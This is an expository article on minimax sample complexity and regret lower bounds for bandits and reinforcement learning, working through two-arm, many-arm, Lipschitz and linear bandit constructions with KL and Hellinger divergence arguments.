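# Sample complexity lower bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning with function approximation

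## What it means to prove a limit on every learning algorithm

A sample complexity lower bound is a theorem that no learning algorithm, including any not yet written, can find good decisions across a given class of problems with fewer than a certain number of trials. Bandits and reinforcement learning are the two standard settings in which the learner produces its own data by acting, and it sees only the consequences of the actions it tried.

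A doctor who must choose one of $A$ treatments, or arms, for each patient with the same illness faces a bandit problem. The doctor sees how the patient responds to the chosen treatment, but not how that patient would have responded to the others. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a two-arm example of how this can mislead a learner. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better by 1/4 on average. Suppose a learner tries each arm once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, its one trial of arm 2 gives 0. It then plays arm 1 in every later round, losing 1/4 per round on average.

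Reinforcement learning adds consequences that unfold over several steps. Think of a robot crossing a cluttered room. Its situation at any moment is a state $s$, and what it does next is an action $a$. The action brings a reward and moves the robot to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. After $H$ steps (the horizon) the episode ends and a new one begins. This is an episodic Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that fixes the action, possibly at random, for every step and state. The optimal value function $Q^\star_h(s,a)$ is the largest expected reward that any policy can still collect from step $h$ onwards after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation

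$$Q^\star_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r_h+\max_{a'}Q^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\ a_h=a\Big],\qquad Q^\star_{H+1}=0,$$

and a policy that always takes the action with the largest $Q^\star$ is optimal. A bandit is the special case of one state and $H=1$.

Function approximation lets a learner use what it has observed in some states to make predictions about states it has never seen. Instead of estimating a separate number for every state, the learner works with a family of functions, such as linear functions of a few features or neural networks, and assumes that the family contains the true function. This works very well for ordinary prediction from a fixed dataset. In least-squares regression with a finite family $\mathcal F$ that contains the true function, the expected error after $n$ examples is of order $\log|\mathcal F|/n$, regardless of the number of possible inputs. Much of the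 theory of lower bounds concerns how far this result carries over to learners that must collect their own data.

### One protocol for both settings

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) puts bandits and reinforcement learning into a single protocol of $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner draws a decision $\pi^t$ from a distribution $p^t$ over a set $\Pi$, where $p^t$ may depend on everything seen so far. The environment then draws a reward $r^t$ and an observation $o^t$ from the distribution $M^\star(\pi^t)$. The true model $M^\star$ assigns such a distribution to every decision. The learner does not know $M^\star$, which stays the same in every round.

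For the doctor, a decision is an arm, and there is no observation beyond the reward. For the robot, a decision is an entire policy, a round is an entire episode, the reward is the episode's total, and the observation is the trajectory of states, actions and rewards. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, a deterministic policy is a table of 50 binary entries, so there are $2^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{15}$. A learner that treated each policy as an unrelated arm would have too many to try. Observing the trajectory lets a learner find out about many policies by running one.

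The learner does know a set of models $\mathcal M$, called the model class, and we assume that it contains $M^\star$. This assumption is called realizability. The function approximation assumption determines which models are in $\mathcal M$. For a linear bandit, $\mathcal M$ is the class of models whose mean reward is a linear function of the decision. If the assumption concerns only $Q^\star$, then $\mathcal M$ consists of all MDPs whose optimal value function lies in the chosen family, whatever their dynamics.

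Assuming realizability makes an upper bound weaker, since real systems seldom fit a chosen family exactly, but it makes a lower bound stronger. A limit on learners who know that the true model lies in $\mathcal M$ also applies to learners who know less. Similarly, a limit for a small class holds for any larger class that contains it, so lower-bound proofs usually construct a small family of hard models and ignore the rest.

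### Regret, risk and the number of samples

Write $f^M(\pi)$ for the mean reward of decision $\pi$ under model $M$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\pi_M$ for the best decision under $M$. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, use two measures of performance. The first is regret, the total reward lost along the way:

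$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=T\,f^{M^\star}(\pi_{M^\star})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p^t}\big[f^{M^\star}(\pi)\big].$$

The second is risk. After $T$ rounds the learner names one final decision $\hat\pi$, drawn if it likes from a distribution $p$, and only that decision counts:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi\sim p}\big[f^{M^\star}(\pi_{M^\star})-f^{M^\star}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Regret suits a doctor who cares about every patient treated, while risk suits a trial meant to recommend one drug at the end. Both are random because the distributions $p^t$ and $p$ depend on the observed data.

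Sample complexity is the number of rounds that brings the risk below a target $\varepsilon$, and a bound on regret gives a bound on it almost for free. Run the algorithm for $T$ rounds, then pick one of the decisions $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$ uniformly at random as the final answer. Its expected shortfall is exactly the expected regret divided by $T$. So, as *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out for MDPs, with credit to earlier work by Jin and colleagues, an expected regret of at most $C\,T^{1-\alpha}$ gives an expected risk of at most $C\,T^{-\alpha}$, which falls below $\varepsilon$ once

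$$T\ \ge\ (C/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Two bandit algorithms illustrate how much the exponent matters. The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule usually plays the arm with the best average and otherwise plays a random arm. Its regret is of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) plays the arm whose mean could still plausibly be the highest given the data, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, also up to logarithms. By the formula, these bounds correspond to $A/\varepsilon^3$ and $A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, respectively. At a target of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee for $\varepsilon$-greedy requires about a hundred times as many rounds as the guarantee for UCB.

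Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define sample complexity more strictly, requiring a small error with high probability. The conversion from regret still works but needs more rounds. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the rule that if $T$ is large enough for the expected average regret to be below $\varepsilon\delta$, the randomly drawn decision is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average. For regret of order $\sqrt T$, the stricter requirement multiplies the number of rounds by $1/\delta^2$, or 400 when $\delta=0.05$. The rule does not carry over to regret bounds tailored to one fixed problem.

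The same conversion turns lower bounds on risk into lower bounds on regret. Suppose that every algorithm has some model in the class on which its expected risk after $T$ rounds is at least $\rho$. Then every algorithm also has a model on which its expected regret is at least $\rho T$, since otherwise drawing one of its past decisions at random would give expected risk below $\rho$. A lower bound on regret does not in general imply a corresponding lower bound on risk, because some decisions are informative but earn little reward, as a biopsy informs a doctor without treating the patient. A learner can make such decisions freely under the risk criterion, but each one adds to its regret.

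### The order of the quantifiers

The benchmark for a class $\mathcal M$ is the minimax regret,

$$\mathfrak M(\mathcal M,T)=\inf_{\text{algorithms}}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb{E}^{M}\big[\mathrm{Reg}(T)\big],$$

the expected regret of the best algorithm on the model that is worst for it. An algorithm here is any sequence of rules $p^1,\dots,p^T$ that turn the history so far into a distribution over decisions, with no limit on computing time. An upper bound on $\mathfrak M$ needs one algorithm and an analysis of it. A lower bound is a statement about all of them: for every algorithm there is a model in $\mathcal M$ on which its expected regret is at least so much.

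The hard model in a lower bound has to depend on the algorithm, because no model class contains a single model on which every algorithm does badly. For any fixed model $M$, the algorithm that plays $\pi_M$ in every round has no regret. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a bandit in which arm 1 gives reward 1 and all other arms give reward 0, which is trivial for an algorithm that happens to start with arm 1. One can picture an opponent who reads the algorithm's code, picks the model, and then cannot change it.

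Two models are enough to show the argument for a single round. In $M_1$ arm 1 has mean 3/4 and arm 2 has mean 1/2, and in $M_2$ the means are swapped. Any algorithm plays arm 1 with some probability $q$, so its expected loss is $(1-q)/4$ under $M_1$ and $q/4$ under $M_2$. These losses add up to 1/4 for every $q$, so at least one of them is 1/8 or more. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an expected loss below 1/8 on both models, although each model on its own is trivial. With more rounds, the data make it easier to tell which model is true, and the main task of a proof is to bound how fast that happens.

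The same calculation shows that if a fair coin chooses between $M_1$ and $M_2$, every algorithm loses exactly 1/8 on average. One distribution over models can therefore be hard for every algorithm, even though no single model is. Since a maximum is never smaller than an average, any lower bound on the average loss is also a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is enough for a proof. When the problem is regular enough, the two can be equal. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) models the problem as a two-player game and uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to conclude that the best worst-case regret equals the best average regret under the least favourable distribution. Foster and colleagues proved this equality in 2021 for their general protocol when there are finitely many decisions, rewards are bounded and each model can produce only countably many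 outcomes.

### What a lower bound is for

An algorithm may perform poorly because of its own design, not because the problem is hard. In the "combination lock", a standard MDP example, there are two actions at each of $H$ steps. The right action leads to the next step, the wrong one ends the episode, and the learner gets a reward only if it chooses the right action at every step. A learner that explores by choosing actions at random needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes, about a billion for $H=30$. A learner that notes where each episode ended can avoid repeating the wrong action there, so it finds the full sequence after at most $H$ failed episodes. A lower bound for every algorithm shows that no method can solve the problem with fewer episodes than the bound.

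When an upper bound matches a lower bound, the search for a better algorithm can stop. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCB on an $A$-armed bandit is at most $8\sqrt{AT\log(T^2/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is a confidence parameter that the user sets. When $T$ exceeds $A$, every algorithm has expected regret of order at least $\sqrt{AT}$ on some bandit with normally distributed rewards. The two bounds differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor, and a refined version of UCB removes the logarithm.

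A very large lower bound can show that the assumptions defining a class are too weak. Foster and Rakhlin report a result by Krishnamurthy and colleagues about classes of MDPs with $S$ states, two actions, horizon $H$ and only $S$ models, so that $\log|\mathcal M|=\log S$. Over $T$ episodes, every algorithm has regret of order at least $\min\{\sqrt{\min\{S,2^H\}\,T},\,T\}$ on some model, whereas by analogy with prediction one would hope for regret that depends on $\log S$. For $S=2^{20}$ and $H=20$, $\log S$ is about 14, but the bound is proportional to $T$ for roughly the first million episodes. Because the bound applies to every algorithm, efficient reinforcement learning requires stronger assumptions about the environment than realizability.

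### In expectation or with some probability

Regret is random, so a lower bound can apply to its expected value or to the probability that it is large, and one kind of bound can be much stronger than the other. Suppose there are $T=10{,}000$ rounds and regret is at most 10,000. Consider two theorems that each give, for every algorithm, a model on which it does badly. In the first, expected regret is at least 1,000. In the second, regret reaches 1,000 with probability at least 0.001. The second theorem allows an algorithm with zero regret in 999 runs out of 1,000 and an expected regret of 1. The first rules this out and implies that regret exceeds 500 with probability at least 5 percent, since otherwise expected regret would be below $500+0.05\times10{,}000=1{,}000$.

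The 2021 paper by Foster, Kakade and colleagues contains a theorem of the weaker kind. Its bound holds with probability at least $\delta/2$ and, up to constants and logarithms, has the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \gtrsim\ \min\{(\mathrm{dec}-15\,\delta)\,T,\ \gamma\},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how much reward a learner must give up to gain information, and $\gamma$ is the exchange rate between the two. The subtraction forces $\delta$ to be small. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds the coefficient is about 0.03 at the relevant $\gamma$ of about 300, if one sets all constants to one. Then $\delta$ must stay below 0.002. At $\delta=0.001$ the theorem yields a regret of about 170 with probability one in two thousand, which amounts to an expected regret of less than 0.1, against a true order of $\sqrt{AT}\approx 316$.

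Such a bound still implies that no algorithm can guarantee regret below 170 with a failure rate under one in two thousand. Good algorithms can achieve failure rates this low with little extra regret. The regret guarantee for UCB grows only like $\sqrt{\log(AT/\delta)}$ as the permitted failure rate $\delta$ shrinks, so in this example lowering $\delta$ from 5 percent to 0.05 percent raises the guaranteed regret by about 15 percent. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that does very well on average but has very high regret on rare occasions. A second theorem in the same paper does bound expected regret, but only by comparing a model with others whose regret is nearly the same for every decision. Foster and colleagues removed that restriction in 2023 with a lower bound on expected regret that holds for all algorithms.

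## How much an algorithm can learn when it chooses its own data

Proving a lower bound over many rounds requires limiting how much the learner's data can reveal about which model is true. Statisticians have long had methods for this when the learner receives a sample of fixed size. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* that interactive data are harder to analyze because the amount of information depends on the algorithm's decisions. For example, a learner that never tries the second arm learns nothing about it, even after ten thousand rounds.

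### Three measures of difference

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions over the same outcomes, with densities $p$ and $q$. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_{E}|P(E)-Q(E)|=\tfrac12\int|p-q|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$ limits how accurately any test can distinguish $P$ from $Q$. Suppose a test looks at an outcome and guesses whether it came from $P$ or $Q$. The probability of guessing $Q$ when $P$ is true, plus the probability of guessing $P$ when $Q$ is true, is at least $1-D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$, and the best test attains this value.

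The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p\,\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

It is zero only when the distributions agree, it changes when $P$ and $Q$ swap places, and it is infinite when $P$ can produce an outcome that $Q$ cannot. The squared Hellinger distance is symmetric and never exceeds 2:

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2=2-2\int\sqrt{pq}.$$

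Foster and Rakhlin prove that $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2\le D_{\mathrm H}^2\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for every pair of distributions. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the three quantities are 0.0100, 0.0101 and 0.0204. For two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by $\Delta$, the KL divergence is $\Delta^2/2$, and the squared Hellinger distance is close to $\Delta^2/4$ when $\Delta$ is small.

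By the data-processing inequality, summarising the data or discarding part of them cannot increase any of these measures. So if the full records of $T$ rounds have nearly the same distribution under two models, then so does anything computed from them, such as how often the learner played arm 1.

### The algorithm's own choices cancel

Take a reference model $\bar M$ and an alternative $M$, and fix an algorithm. Write $z^t=(r^t,o^t)$ for the reward and observation in round $t$, and $\mathcal H^T$ for the full history $\pi^1,z^1,\dots,\pi^T,z^T$. Under $M$ the history has probability

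$$\mathbb P^M(\mathcal H^T)=\prod_{t=1}^T p^t(\pi^t\mid\mathcal H^{t-1})\;M(z^t\mid\pi^t).$$

The first factor in each round is the algorithm's rule for choosing a decision given the past. The learner does not know the model, so this rule is the same under $\bar M$ as under $M$, and it drops out of the likelihood ratio:

$$\log\frac{\mathbb P^{\bar M}(\mathcal H^T)}{\mathbb P^{M}(\mathcal H^T)}=\sum_{t=1}^T\log\frac{\bar M(z^t\mid\pi^t)}{M(z^t\mid\pi^t)}.$$

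Now average over histories drawn under $\bar M$. Once $\pi^t$ is fixed, the average of the $t$-th term is the KL divergence between $\bar M(\pi^t)$ and $M(\pi^t)$. Let $N_\pi$ be the number of rounds in which the algorithm plays $\pi$. Grouping the rounds by decision gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\bar M}\,\|\,\mathbb P^{M}\big)=\sum_{\pi}\mathbb E^{\bar M}[N_\pi]\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar M(\pi)\,\|\,M(\pi)\big).$$

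Each play of $\pi$ adds a fixed amount to the total, no matter when or why the algorithm plays it. The algorithm therefore affects the total only through its expected play counts under the reference model $\bar M$. If two models differ only at arm 7, and the algorithm plays arm 7 about 20 times on average under $\bar M$, then the whole history gives as much information for distinguishing the models as about 20 plays of arm 7, however long the game lasts.

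Foster and Rakhlin describe the algorithm by its average profile $p_{\bar M}$, the distribution of its decision in a uniformly random round when $\bar M$ is true. The KL divergence between the distributions of the history under $\bar M$ and under $M$ is then $T$ times the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar M(\pi)\|M(\pi))$ over $\pi\sim p_{\bar M}$. Expected regret under a model also depends on the algorithm only through its profile under that model. A lower bound proof can therefore replace any algorithm, however complex, with one distribution over decisions for each model.

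The cancellation also occurs within an episode of reinforcement learning. A policy's action probabilities are the same under both models, so only visits to state-action pairs where the rewards or transitions differ contribute to the divergence.

### The same rule for Hellinger distance

The KL divergence can exaggerate how easy it is to tell two models apart. Suppose an arm gives reward 1 with probability 0.01 and reward 0 otherwise under $\bar M$, and always gives reward 0 under $M$. The KL divergence from $\bar M$ to $M$ is infinite because a single reward of 1 rules out $M$, but under $\bar M$ a learner needs about 100 plays on average to see one. The squared Hellinger distance for one play is about 0.01, which is consistent with needing about 100 plays.

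The drawback is that squared Hellinger distance has no exact addition rule. If the learner fixed all its decisions in advance, the rounds would be independent, the quantity $1-\frac12D_{\mathrm H}^2$ would multiply across rounds, and the squared distance between histories would be at most the sum of the per-round distances. When the learner adapts to its data, the inequality holds with an extra factor $C$:

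$$D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(\mathbb P^{M},\mathbb P^{\bar M}\big)\le C\,T\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p_{\bar M}}\Big[D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Foster and colleagues proved the bound in 2021 with $C=100\log T$. In every round, they mixed a small share $\lambda$ of one model's outcome distribution into the other's. The first model's likelihood ratio against this mixture is at most $1/\lambda$, so the KL divergence is at most $2+\log(1/\lambda)$ times the squared Hellinger distance, and the exact chain rule for KL can be used to sum over rounds. To keep the mixing from changing the distribution of the whole history much, $\lambda$ must be of order $1/T$, which produces the $\log T$ factor.

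*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) removes the logarithm, and Foster and Rakhlin use the inequality with $C=7$. For $T=10{,}000$ the old factor is about 920, so the new one is about 130 times smaller. In bandit proofs the squared distance usually grows with the square of the gap between arms, so the smaller $C$ allows a gap about 11 times as large, and the regret bound grows in proportion. The 2021 paper already had a better factor, $3\log V$, for models whose likelihood ratios never exceed $V$. For coins with success probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, that factor is 3.3.

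With either rule one can work out how an algorithm behaves under $\bar M$ and carry the conclusion over to $M$, a step known as a change of measure. The simplest version uses total variation: the average of any quantity $h$ between 0 and 1 differs by at most $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$ under the two distributions. Foster and colleagues also prove a version that is better for small averages,

$$\mathbb E_P[h]\le 3\,\mathbb E_Q[h]+4\,D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q).$$

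Suppose the average loss per round is 0.1 under $P$ and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.01. The total variation distance may then be as large as 0.1, so the simple version allows the loss under $Q$ to be zero. The second version gives a lower bound of 0.02 on that loss.

### Two arms and ten thousand rounds

For the bandit bounds below, KL divergence is enough. The remaining ingredient is the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which holds for every event $E$ with complement $E^c$:

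$$P(E)+Q(E^c)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\exp\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\big).$$

If $E$ is the event that a test guesses $Q$, the left side is the sum of the test's two error probabilities. The inequality gives this sum a positive lower bound whenever the divergence is finite.

The proof first bounds the left side below by $\int\min(p,q)$, because every outcome contributes either $p$ or $q$. Next, since $pq=\min(p,q)\max(p,q)$ and $\int\max(p,q)\le2$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $\int\min(p,q)\ge\frac12(\int\sqrt{pq})^2$. Finally, $\int\sqrt{pq}$ is the average under $P$ of $\exp(\frac12\log(q/p))$, so Jensen's inequality shows that it is at least $\exp(-\frac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q))$.

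Consider a bandit with two arms, normally distributed rewards of variance 1, and $T=10{,}000$ rounds. Under $\bar M$, arm 1 has mean 0.005 and arm 2 has mean 0. Under $M$, arm 1 still has mean 0.005, but arm 2 has mean 0.010. So arm 1 is better under $\bar M$ and arm 2 is better under $M$, by 0.005 in both cases.

The models differ only at arm 2, where the means are 0.01 apart, so each play of arm 2 adds $0.01^2/2=0.00005$ to the KL divergence between the two histories. No algorithm can play arm 2 more than 10,000 times, so the divergence is at most 0.5.

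Let $E$ be the event that the algorithm plays arm 1 in at most 5,000 rounds. If $\bar M$ is true and $E$ happens, the algorithm loses at least $5{,}000\times0.005=25$. If $M$ is true and $E$ does not happen, it also loses at least 25. The two expected regrets therefore add up to at least

$$25\,\big(\mathbb P^{\bar M}(E)+\mathbb P^{M}(E^c)\big)\ \ge\ 25\cdot\tfrac12e^{-0.5}\ \approx\ 7.6,$$

and at least one of them is 3.8 or more. For comparison, an algorithm that ignores its data and picks arms by coin flip has an expected regret of 25 under either model. The argument also shows that on one of the two models the regret reaches 25 with probability at least 15 percent, so the bound does not rest on rare disasters.

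### Why the critical gap is 1/√T

Write $\Delta$ for the gap, so that the means are $(\Delta,0)$ under $\bar M$ and $(\Delta,2\Delta)$ under $M$. The same steps give a regret of at least

$$\frac{T\Delta}{8}\,e^{-2T\Delta^2}$$

on one of the two models. For $T=10{,}000$ this yields:

| Gap $\Delta$ | KL divergence at most | Loss from playing the worse arm half the time | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
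| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 100 | 0.008 |

At a gap of 0.0005 the learner can hardly tell which arm is better, but each mistake adds very little regret. At 0.02 each mistake adds much more, but the learner has enough data to avoid them. The bound is largest at $\Delta=1/(2\sqrt T)$, which is 0.005 here, where it is about $0.038\sqrt T$. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ plays, so after $T$ rounds the learner still can't reliably detect gaps of order $1/\sqrt T$ or smaller.

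The argument also applies to risk. Let $E$ be the event that the learner's final answer is arm 2. A wrong answer has risk $\Delta$ under either model, so one of the two expected risks is at least $(\Delta/4)e^{-2T\Delta^2}$. This holds even if the learner pulls the informative arm in every round, because the divergence bound already covers that case. Setting $\Delta=8\varepsilon$ shows that a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ requires $T\ge\log 2/(128\,\varepsilon^2)$.

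Larger gaps become useful when the question is how bad the regret can be on an unlucky run. Choose $\Delta$ so that $2T\Delta^2=\log(1/(4\delta))$. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality then gives one of the two models a regret of at least $T\Delta/2$ with probability at least $\delta$, which works out as

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{4\delta}}.$$

For $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$ this is about 83. It grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ as the permitted failure rate $\delta$ shrinks, as does the guarantee for UCB. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, cannot give such a result, because it is trivial once the divergence reaches 2 and the divergence here is 5.5. It gives a better bound when the divergence is small. In the example with gap 0.005, it raises the lower bound on regret from 3.8 to 6.25.

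All of this depends on the noise. With normal rewards, the divergence per play is proportional to $\Delta^2$, and this holds approximately for most smooth families of distributions when $\Delta$ is small. But suppose an arm with mean $\mu$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward of $\mu+1$ or $\mu-1$ with equal probability. The learner can then compute $\mu$ from a single reward, because a reward of at least 1 must be $\mu+1$ and any other reward must be $\mu-1$. It can identify the best arm after trying each arm once, even though the variance of the rewards is still 1.

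### Many arms, and an alternative that depends on the algorithm

UCB has regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ on $A$ arms, up to logarithms, but the two-armed argument gives a lower bound of only $\sqrt T$. Adding arms to the two models does not improve the bound if the pair of models stays fixed. An algorithm designed for that pair can play only the two arms that are best under one model or the other, and its regret is then of order $\sqrt T$ however many arms there are. Foster and Rakhlin note that even for ordinary bandits, the number of decisions appears in the bound only if the choice of the pair depends on the algorithm.

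Let $\bar M$ give arm 1 mean $\Delta$ and all other arms mean 0. For each $j\ge2$, let $M_j$ be the same model except that arm $j$ has mean $2\Delta$. Now fix an algorithm and consider how it behaves when $\bar M$ is true. Its expected plays of arms $2,\dots,A$ add up to at most $T$, so there is an arm $j$ among them that it plays at most $T/(A-1)$ times on average. Take $M_j$ as the alternative. The two models differ only at arm $j$, so

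$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\bar M}\,\|\,\mathbb P^{M_j}\big)=\mathbb E^{\bar M}[N_j]\,\frac{(2\Delta)^2}{2}\le\frac{2T\Delta^2}{A-1}.$$

The rest of the two-armed argument goes through unchanged. With $\Delta=\frac12\sqrt{(A-1)/T}$ the divergence is again at most 1/2, and for $T\ge A-1$ the regret on $\bar M$ or on $M_j$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{27}\sqrt{(A-1)\,T}.$$

With 101 arms and 10,000 rounds, the gap is 0.05, which would be far too easy to detect if there were only two arms. Here the algorithm has 100 arms to check besides arm 1, so it plays at least one of them at most 100 times on average. It is then as uncertain about that arm as it was in the two-arm case about a gap of 0.005 after 10,000 plays. The lower bound on regret rises from 3.8 with two arms to 38.

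The choice of $j$ does not depend on what happens during play. It depends only on the algorithm's expected play counts under $\bar M$, which are fixed once the algorithm is, so $M_j$ is an ordinary fixed model. The algorithm may well play arm $j$ more often when $M_j$ is true. The small divergence limits how much more, because to change its behaviour it must first notice that arm $j$ is better, and under $\bar M$ it collects too little evidence to separate the two cases reliably. (One can also average over all the alternatives instead of picking one, an approach that becomes essential for linear bandits.)

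Foster and Rakhlin prove the same rate slightly differently. If the algorithm plays arm 1 in fewer than half of the rounds under $\bar M$, it has large regret under $\bar M$. Otherwise, they pick the arm it plays least and use total variation to show that it still plays that arm too rarely when the arm is the best one. The argument is simpler when $T$ is smaller than the number of arms, because some arm is likely to go untried, and the worst-case regret is at least $T/2$.

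The factor $\sqrt T$ comes from the noise, and it disappears if a single play is conclusive. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, all arms pay normally distributed rewards with mean 1/2, except that one arm $j$ may instead pay 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. One play of arm $j$ is enough to identify it, since a normal reward is almost never exactly 0 or 1. Consider the first $A/2$ rounds under the model with no special arm. The expected number of plays of some arm $j$ is at most 1/2, so with probability at least 1/2 the algorithm never plays that arm. Making $j$ the special arm changes nothing until the algorithm plays it, so with probability at least 1/2 the algorithm loses 1/4 in each of these rounds. The expected regret is therefore at least $A/16$. An algorithm that tries each arm once and then stays with the special arm loses at most $A/4$, so the regret is of order $A$ and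 does not grow with $T$.

### Bumps in cells: Lipschitz bandits

The same method applies to infinitely many decisions when the rewards vary smoothly. In a Lipschitz bandit the decisions are the points of the cube $[0,1]^d$, and the mean rewards of two points differ by at most the distance between them, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. A doctor choosing the doses of $d$ drugs faces such a problem if similar doses have similar effects. The learner can draw conclusions about points near those it has tried, but it can still miss a small peak far from all of them.

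Divide the cube into $m^d$ cells of side $1/m$. A bump of height $b$ is a function that equals $b$ at the centre of a cell and falls off with slope 1 until it reaches zero. It fits inside the cell if $b\le1/(2m)$. Set $\Delta=1/(4m)$. In the reference model, the mean reward is a bump of height $\Delta$ in cell 1 and zero everywhere else. The alternative $M_j$ adds a bump of height $2\Delta$ in cell $j$, the tallest that fits.

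The cells now play the part of arms. Under the reference model any decision outside cell 1 loses $\Delta$, and under $M_j$ any decision outside cell $j$ loses at least $\Delta$. The two models agree outside cell $j$, and a play inside it adds at most $(2\Delta)^2/2$ to the divergence. Whatever the algorithm, there is a cell other than cell 1 that it visits at most $T/(m^d-1)$ times on average under the reference model. On one of the two models the regret is therefore at least

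$$\frac{T\Delta}{8}\exp\Big(-\frac{2T\Delta^2}{m^d-1}\Big).$$

What is new is that the number of cells and the height of the bumps are no longer independent. Narrower bumps leave more places to hide, but they must also be lower, so missing one costs less. The exponent equals $-1/2$ when $T=4m^2(m^d-1)$, which is of order $m^{d+2}$. So $m$ should be of order $T^{1/(d+2)}$, and the bound, which is of order $T/m$, becomes

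$$T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}$$

up to a factor that depends on $d$.

For two drugs and a 10 by 10 grid, $\Delta$ is 0.025, $T$ is 39,600 and the regret is at least 75. For a 20 by 20 grid, $T$ is about 16 times as large and the bound is about 600, which is 8 times as large. This matches the exponent 3/4, since $16^{3/4} = 8$.

Foster and colleagues list this rate as tight up to logarithmic factors. UCB achieves it, up to those factors, when run on the centres of the $m^d$ cells as if they were unrelated arms. Its regret against the best centre is of order $\sqrt{m^dT}$ up to logarithms, and the best centre is worse than the best point by at most $1/(2m)$ per round. Taking $m$ of order $T^{1/(d+2)}$ balances the two losses and gives $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$.

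Smoothness therefore makes an infinite set of decisions learnable, but the number of rounds needed rises quickly with the dimension. Regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ for one drug and like $T^{11/12}$ for ten. To halve the average regret per round, a learner needs about 8 times as many rounds with one drug and about 4,096 times as many with ten.

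## Linear bandits and many unknown coordinates at once

With 100 drugs, the Lipschitz assumption allows a regret of order $T^{101/102}$, which is hardly better than not learning at all. A linear bandit makes a much stronger assumption. Each decision is a vector $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_d)$, and its mean reward is

$$f(\pi)=\langle\pi,\theta\rangle=\pi_1\theta_1+\dots+\pi_d\theta_d$$

for some unknown parameter vector $\theta$. The learner knows which vectors it may choose (the action set) and sees a noisy reward for each choice. For the doctor, $\pi_i$ could be the dose of drug $i$ relative to the usual dose, and $\theta_i$ the effect of one extra unit. The drugs must then have effects proportional to their doses, and they must not interact.

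Linear bandits are the simplest case of function approximation. If each of 100 doses can be high or low, there are $2^{100}$ decisions, about $10^{30}$, but 100 numbers determine all their mean rewards. Each trial therefore gives the learner information about decisions it has never made. Foster and Rakhlin call this generalising across decisions.

Dani, Hayes and Kakade showed in 2008 that regret of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, is achievable for any action set with bounded mean rewards. They also proved a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$, using products of two-dimensional disks as the action set. This is a factor of $\sqrt d$ larger than the regret for a bandit with $d$ unrelated arms, which is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, although both problems have $d$ unknown numbers. Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2020 textbook on bandits gives a much shorter proof of the lower bound that uses a cube instead.

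### Flipping one sign at a time

Let the action set be the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and let the noise be normal with variance 1. Suppose the learner even knows that every entry of $\theta$ is either $1/\sqrt T$ or $-1/\sqrt T$, so that only the $d$ signs are unknown. The best decision matches all the signs and earns $d/\sqrt T$ per round. In a cube the choice of one coordinate does not restrict the others, so the regret splits into a sum:

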